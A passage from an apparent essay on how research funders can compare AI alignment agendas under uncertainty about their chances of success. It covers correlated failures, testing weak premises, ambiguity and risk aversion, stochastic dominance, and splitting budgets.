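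For research projects, the most important such quantity is the chance that at least one succeeds. If each of 50 independent projects succeeds with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)⁵⁰. With p known to be 1.45%, this is 48%, so the chance of at least one success is 52%. If all 50 projects instead share one unknown p with B's log-uniform distribution, we have to calculate the chance for each value of p and then average over that distribution.

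| Range of the shared p | Credence | Chance of at least one success in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 0.1% | one third | 2% |
| 0.1% to 1% | one third | 17% |
| 1% to 10% | one third | 76% |
| Whole range | 1 | 32% |

The expected number of successes is 0.72 whether p is known or is uncertain and shared by all the attempts. When p is shared, successes tend to occur together, so if there are any, there are 2.3 on average, compared with 1.4 when p is known. Once p is high, raising it further adds little to the chance of at least one success. With 50 attempts, that chance is already 92% at p = 5%, so raising p to 10% can't increase it much. Sandberg and colleagues similarly found a substantial chance of an empty galaxy, because billions of planets share the same unknown probability of producing life.

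Adding projects of the same kind helps much less than it seems to. With 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 95% if p is known to be 1.45%, but only to 51% if p is shared and unknown. A funder who wants at least one success should therefore prefer projects that rest on different premises, and may reasonably accept a lower mean to get them.

The preference can reverse if more than one success is needed. Suppose a safe system needs three of the 50 projects to work, because each supplies a different part. The chance of at least three successes is 3.6% when p is known and 10% when p is uncertain and shared by all the projects. Sharing a premise therefore helps a set of complementary projects, although it hurts a set of backups.

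Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider defence in depth, in which finished safety techniques back one another up. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, they fail together 10% of the time, and a single technique with a 1% failure rate would be ten times safer. Partial correlation is nearly as damaging. If there is a 5% chance of some condition that defeats all ten, adding more techniques with the same weakness cannot bring the risk below 5%.

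Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques, including training on human feedback and debates between AI systems, against seven general conditions that might make them fail, such as sudden jumps in AI capability. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many weaknesses, though they differ noticeably. They argue that funders should often favour a technique that fails in different circumstances from the rest, even if it is more likely to fail. This argument supports speculative agendas only when they avoid the shared weaknesses. Some of the techniques are hard to combine because they require different ways of training a model, but Dung and Mai still see value in keeping a method in reserve in case conditions change.

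### Testing the weakest premise

Suppose B depends on two premises, one with a 90% chance of being true and one with a 10% chance, and would have a 16% chance of success if both were true. Its overall chance is again about 1.45%. Confirming the strong premise would raise this only to 1.6%, so the funder would still choose A and gain nothing from the test. Confirming the weak premise would raise B's chance to 14.5%, well above A's. A free test of the weak premise therefore increases the funder's expected chance of success from 2.52% to 3.7%, even though there is a 90% chance that the test will show the premise is false.

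Cost can change which premise to test first. If two premises have chances q₁ and q₂ of being true, and their tests cost c₁ and c₂, starting with premise 1 costs c₁ + q₁c₂ on average, because the other test is needed only if premise 1 survives. Starting with premise 2 costs c₂ + q₂c₁. It is cheaper to start with premise 1 if

(1 − q₁) ÷ c₁ > (1 − q₂) ÷ c₂

so the team should begin with the premise that has the highest chance of failure per dollar. That is usually the weakest one, but if testing the 10% premise costs 10 and testing the 90% premise costs 0.5, it is slightly cheaper to start with the safe one. Commoncog's *A Better Way To Allocate Your Career Time* recommends a similar rule, taken from the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, which is to do tasks in order of how informative they are per unit of time.

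A test of a premise is worth far more when many projects depend on it. Suppose 50 projects, each costing 1 unit, depend on a premise with a 10% chance of being true. Each project has a 14.5% chance of success if the premise is true and none if it is false. Funding all of them costs 50 units and gives almost exactly a 10% chance of at least one success. If the funder first spends 3 units on a decisive test, and funds 47 of the projects only if the premise passes, the chance of at least one success is practically the same and the expected cost is 7.7 units. Weitzman suspected that, other things being equal, searchers should first open boxes whose contents are correlated with the others, because opening one reveals something about the rest. He found no simple rule for doing so, and his reservation prices assume that the boxes are independent.

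All these gains depend on having time to act on the result. Weitzman notes that a binding deadline works much like a limit on the number of boxes Pandora may open, and shifts the best policy towards less risky options. In his example, a company with time to develop only one process should choose alpha. If the funder has to wait for B's pilot before starting anything, waiting is worthwhile only if there is at least an 81% chance that enough time will remain afterwards for a full project. Otherwise, the funder should back A at once. A funder with several years can also test a shared premise before deciding about the 50 projects that depend on it. If there is only time for one round of grants, nobody can use the test result, and it is better to spread the grants across agendas that don't all depend on the same premise.

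## Decision rules that reduce the influence of the tail

A funder may accept B's distribution but not want its top few per cent to decide a grant. Several decision rules give this tail less weight. They can change the ranking of A and B only under the uncapped lognormal, where B's mean is 2.87% and A's is 2.52%. If p cannot exceed 100%, A already leads under most shapes, and these rules extend its lead. The scores below use the uncapped lognormal unless stated otherwise.

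### Ranking by the median

Ranking by median puts A well ahead of B, at 2.24% against 0.32%. This rule is attractive because nobody has to judge the tail. B's median hardly changes between the lognormal, logit-normal and log-uniform distributions, while its mean ranges from 1.9% to 2.9%. People who disagree about B's best cases can therefore still agree on its median.

A funder who ranks agendas by median can also overlook large chances of success. If the funder has 40% credence that an agenda has a 25% chance of success and 60% credence that it has none, its overall chance is 10% but its median is zero. The funder would therefore prefer ten agendas with a known 0.1% chance each to ten like this one, which would reduce the expected number of successes from 1 to 0.01.

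The upper half of B's distribution supplies 98% of its mean. A defender of expected value would say that if the funder accepts this distribution, ranking by median ignores nearly all of B's expected benefit. On this view, a funder who thinks the high values are less likely than the distribution implies should give them less probability, which lowers B's mean, and still rank by expected value.

### Capping the highest values

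A milder rule counts every value above an agenda's own 95th percentile as equal to that percentile. A then scores 2.46% and B scores 1.43%. The justification is that people judge rare cases badly, so no one should win a grant because of claims about the top 5%.

The choice of the 95th percentile is arbitrary, though in this comparison a 99th-percentile cap would also put A first, by 2.5% to 2.1%. The arbitrariness is a bigger problem when credence is concentrated at a few separate values. Suppose an agenda has a 90% chance of success if one conjecture is true and no chance otherwise. With a 5.1% credence in the conjecture, the cap has no effect and the agenda scores 4.6%. With a 4.9% credence, the agenda's 95th percentile is zero, so the cap reduces its score to zero.

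Under the cap, B's backer gains nothing by raising the estimate of its 99th percentile, but can still put B ahead by raising the estimate of its 95th percentile from 10% to about 19%. Without the cap, a 95th percentile of 8.9% would be enough.

A cap is easier to defend when it expresses a belief about the quantity. *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, uses such a cap in its estimate of how intensely shrimp can feel relative to humans. The distribution is lognormal, with 90% of the credence between 0.01 and 2 times the human level and a ceiling at 5 times. The ceiling lowers the mean from about 0.52 to 0.44, which matches the mean from a separate model. A funder who thinks no research programme of B's kind could have more than a 30% chance of success can set a ceiling for the same reason. This changes the funder's credences,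 but the funder still ranks programmes by expected value.

### Aversion to uncertainty about probabilities

Many people dislike not knowing the odds, even when their best estimate of the odds is the same. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. The smooth ambiguity model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, gives it a formula. As *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) explains the model, a person who is unsure which probabilities are right works out the expected utility under each candidate, transforms the results with a function φ, and then averages them. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the expected utility for a given p is p itself, so

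score = mean of φ(p)

A linear φ gives the ordinary mean. A φ that flattens as p rises gives less weight to high values of p. With φ(p) = √p, for example, a success probability of 16% counts four times as much as one of 1%, rather than sixteen times.

Applying φ in reverse turns the score back into a probability, a form of the model that appears in *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes* (2024). The result is the known chance of success that the person would find exactly as good as the uncertain one. For a lognormal p and φ(p) = p to the power 1 − γ, where γ measures the aversion, it is

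equivalent known chance = median × exp((1 − γ)σ²/2)

| Aversion γ | Agenda A | Agenda B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the mean) | 2.52% | 2.87% |
| 0.25 | 2.45% | 1.65% |
| 0.5 (the square root) | 2.37% | 0.95% |
| 1 (the median) | 2.24% | 0.32% |

At γ = 1 the power function becomes a logarithm, so ranking lognormal agendas by their medians amounts to a fairly strong aversion to ambiguity. B's initial lead is so small that it disappears once γ exceeds 0.06.

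Ambiguity aversion doesn't always favour the modest agenda. One case Klibanoff and colleagues have in mind is a manager whose experts disagree about a venture's chance of success. Suppose a director gives an agenda a 10% chance of success, a critic gives it 0.01%, and the funder trusts them equally. The square-root rule lowers the agenda's score from 5.0% to 2.7%, which is still above A's 2.4%.

The result also depends on how a rule represents ambiguity. An older approach uses a set of possible probabilities and no credences over them. The most cautious version, which Klibanoff and colleagues treat as the limit of infinite aversion in their own model, scores each option by its worst case. With the 90% ranges as the sets, A gets 1% and B gets 0.01%. The philosopher Lara Buchak describes a less extreme version, called α-maximin. In Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our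 Charitable Giving?*, the score is

α × best case + (1 − α) × worst case

and anyone with an α below 0.5 counts as ambiguity-averse. At α = 0.25, A scores 2.0% and B scores 2.5%. A funder who is quite averse to ambiguity by this definition would therefore rank B first, and A leads only if α is below about 0.17. Since the rule looks only at the two ends of the range, B's 10% gets a quarter of the weight even though its backer thinks higher values have only a 5% chance.

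Klibanoff and colleagues call the normative case for such preferences "debatable", but think many people would stand by them after reflection. Their reason is that a 20% guess about which expert is best informed is weaker information than a known 20% chance in a lottery, and deserves more caution.

That caution can lead a funder to pass over an agenda with a much higher overall chance of success. Suppose the funder gives 10% credence to an agenda having a 60% chance of success and 90% to it having none. Its overall chance is 6%, but the square-root rule scores it at only 0.6% because the rule in effect squares the 10% credence. A funder who follows the rule would instead back A, which has a 2.5% chance, and give up 3.5 percentage points of success probability.

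A funder can find out whether they are ambiguity-averse or just don't believe the estimate by imagining a lottery with a known 2.6% chance of delivering the same benefit as B. If they prefer the lottery because 2.87% seems too high for B, they should lower B's estimate. If they accept the 2.87% and still prefer the lottery, they are ambiguity-averse, and are giving up about a quarter of a percentage point in the chance of success to have known odds. Someone who has already lowered a noisy estimate towards a prior should be especially careful about adding an ambiguity penalty, since it may count the same doubt twice.

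### Aversion to risk

Risk aversion concerns outcomes whose chances are known. In Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, a risk-averse person gives less weight to unlikely improvements. Her example is a trip to the beach that is worth 2 in cold weather, 3 in warm and 6 in hot, with chances of 20%, 40% and 40%. The trip is certain to be worth at least 2, with an 80% chance of 1 more and a 40% chance of a further 3. Its expected utility is 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 4. A risk-averse person first applies a function r to the chances of these improvements. If r squares them, the trip is worth 2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12.

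For a grant that either succeeds or achieves nothing, only one step remains:

score = r(overall chance of success) × benefit of success

An agenda's overall chance of success is the mean of p, which is higher for B than for A. A more cautious r cannot put A ahead of B, because r never falls as the chance rises and the benefit is the same for both agendas. For example, squaring the chance gives 0.082% for B and 0.064% for A. This rule does not reduce the influence of the tail of a distribution over p, because it takes the mean of p as given.

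Squaring the chances can change the ranking when benefits differ. An agenda with a 1% chance of achieving three times as much as A has a higher expected value than A, but squaring the chances gives it less than half of A's score.

Risk aversion can also make alignment research as a whole more attractive. Buchak compares three programmes with the same expected benefit. A risk-averse person prefers the one that makes a catastrophe less likely, because it helps in the worst cases, then the one that brings a small, certain improvement, and lastly the one that makes an enormous success more likely. Research to prevent an AI catastrophe is a programme of the first kind. But A and B both aim to prevent the same catastrophe, so this argument doesn't help to choose between them.

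### How these rules changed one ranking

Rethink Priorities applied several such rules to charitable projects, including two hypothetical ones that aim to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). The riskier project has a higher expected benefit but is less likely to have any effect, and any effect it does have is more likely to be harmful. The table gives the value per $1,000 in orders of magnitude, assuming the effects last for 10,000 to 100,000 years. A score of 5 means at least 100,000 units of benefit, and a negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing.

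| Rule | Riskier project | Conservative project |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 5 | 4 |
| Lower ambiguity aversion | 3 | 4 |
| Higher ambiguity aversion | −5 | 4 |
| Risk aversion about the state of the world | 4 | 3 |
| Risk aversion about the difference the grant makes | −5 | −3 |

The order reverses even at the lower level of ambiguity aversion, as it does for A and B. Risk aversion about the state of the world does not change the order. The last rule is based on the grant's own effect, so it penalises wasting money or doing harm, and both projects fall below zero. Rethink Priorities reports that a fairly modest degree of this attitude is enough to reject every existential-risk project in the study. Someone with that degree of it would choose a gamble to save 1,000 people over saving 10 for certain only if the gamble had at least a 3% chance of working, compared with the 1% that expected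 value requires.

The negative scores depend on a chance of doing harm, so they don't carry over to B, whose success probability cannot be negative. But these rules are extremely sensitive to any such chance. If B had a 1% chance of doing as much harm as its success would do good, its expected value would still be positive, at 1.87 percentage points, but its score would be negative if r squares the chances. Even a 1-in-2,000 chance of harm would make the score negative. A funder who uses such a rule therefore needs a careful estimate of how likely an agenda is to backfire, and that estimate may be as speculative as the upper tail of p.

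The study leaves out diminishing returns, and many of its inputs are guesses. The reversal is therefore better evidence that the rules can change a ranking than of how any actual project ranks.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

Some people would treat sufficiently unlikely outcomes as impossible. The usual motive is a case like the one in Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty*, where a stranger claims magical powers and offers an astronomical reward tomorrow in return for your wallet today. Maximizing expected value means handing over the wallet if the reward is large enough, however little you believe the stranger. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) discusses a more practical version. On one estimate, the future could contain the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. A 10⁻³⁰ chance of securing that future would then be worth 10²² lives in expectation, far more than any ordinary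 charity could save.

This rule is poorly suited to B. B's overall chance of success is about 2% to 3%, depending on the shape of the distribution, and people don't treat a 2% risk of dying in surgery as zero. The case for B also doesn't depend on an enormous payoff, because success is worth the same for both agendas. If the funder considers the chance that a grant prevents a catastrophe, the figures for A and B shrink by the same factor, so a threshold would almost always remove both agendas or neither.

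The funder could apply the threshold to parts of B's distribution and ignore the 5% of credence that accounts for most of its mean. But the result depends on how finely they divide the distribution. If they divide the distributions for A and B into slices of 1% each, every slice falls below a 5% threshold, and both agendas get a value of zero.

Tarsney's alternative to expected value is stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if, for every payoff level, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. Hardly anyone defends choosing a dominated option. With a single prize of fixed size, the option with the higher overall chance dominates, so anyone who accepts overall chances of 2.87% for B and 2.52% for A has to choose B. Buchak's rule also ranks B higher. The smooth ambiguity model can still rank A higher, but only because it doesn't combine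 uncertainty about p and uncertainty about the outcome into one overall chance.

When prizes differ, dominance alone ranks few options. For example, it doesn't require anyone to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving 10. Tarsney shows that it requires much more of people who care about the total amount of good in the world and are very unsure of the background total, the amount there will be regardless of what they do. In his example, a gamble has a 50% chance of causing one death and a chance q of saving two lives. Its expected value is positive if q is above 25%. If the person's 95% range for the background total extends 500 lives either side of its midpoint, the gamble dominates doing nothing once q exceeds about 25.2%, so in an ordinary case like this, dominance and expected value give almost the same threshold.

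Expected value and stochastic dominance can disagree when the choice is between a tiny chance of a huge benefit and a certain benefit. With the same background uncertainty, no gamble can stochastically dominate saving 10 lives for certain unless its chance of success is at least 5.8%, however many lives it might save. If the background range is 100 times wider, that minimum falls to 0.06%. The probability below which a funder may disregard a gamble therefore depends on the background uncertainty, and this limit applies only when the stakes differ. Rethink Priorities still calculates expected values for its own decisions because it thinks they usually give the same answer as expected value with tiny probabilities rounded down. It uses the risk-averse rules as additional checks.

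### Splitting the budget

Funders often respond to a close ranking by backing both agendas. But if each dollar adds as much to an agenda's chance of success as the last one did, maximizing expected value means giving the whole budget to the agenda with the higher mean, even if its lead is narrow.

Diminishing returns can justify splitting a budget between A and B even for a funder with no aversion to risk. If returns diminish in the same way for both, the logit-normal means of 2.53% for A and 2.15% for B imply that B's first dollar adds 85% as much as A's first dollar. Splitting has a higher expected value than funding A alone when A's last dollar would add less than B's first.

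Suppose an agenda's chance of success grows with the square root of its funding, so that a quarter of the full grant gives half the full chance. The best split then funds each agenda in proportion to the square of its mean, which gives A 58% and B 42%. This raises the expected number of successes from 0.025, the result of funding A alone, to 0.033, an increase of nearly a third. Using medians instead of means would give B only 2% of the budget and lose nearly two thirds of that gain.

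Returns don't always diminish. If an agenda needs a team of ten before it can do anything useful, two teams of five may achieve nothing. Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic model includes such a minimum, but returns diminish above it, which favours agendas that few people are working on.

Aversion to risk or ambiguity can justify a split even if returns are constant. According to Buchak, a risk-averse donor gains most from splitting when one project succeeds exactly when the other fails, as might happen with two medical research programmes that assume opposite causes of a disease. Under ambiguity aversion, the benefit depends on whether the possible probabilities offset each other. Suppose one agenda has a 4% chance of success if neural networks are tractable to explain and none otherwise, another has a 4% chance only if they aren't, and the two cases are equally likely. Either agenda alone has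 an overall chance of 2%, which the square-root rule values at only 1%. If returns are constant, splitting the budget equally gives a 2% chance in both cases, so the rule values the split at the full 2%. The split has the same expected value as either agenda alone.

A funder can sometimes hedge without splitting their own money. Buchak points out that if everybody else is giving to one of two charities, a donor who wants to reduce the overall risk should give to the other. Similarly, if the rest of the field already funds agendas like A, a cautious funder with a small budget might put all of it into B.
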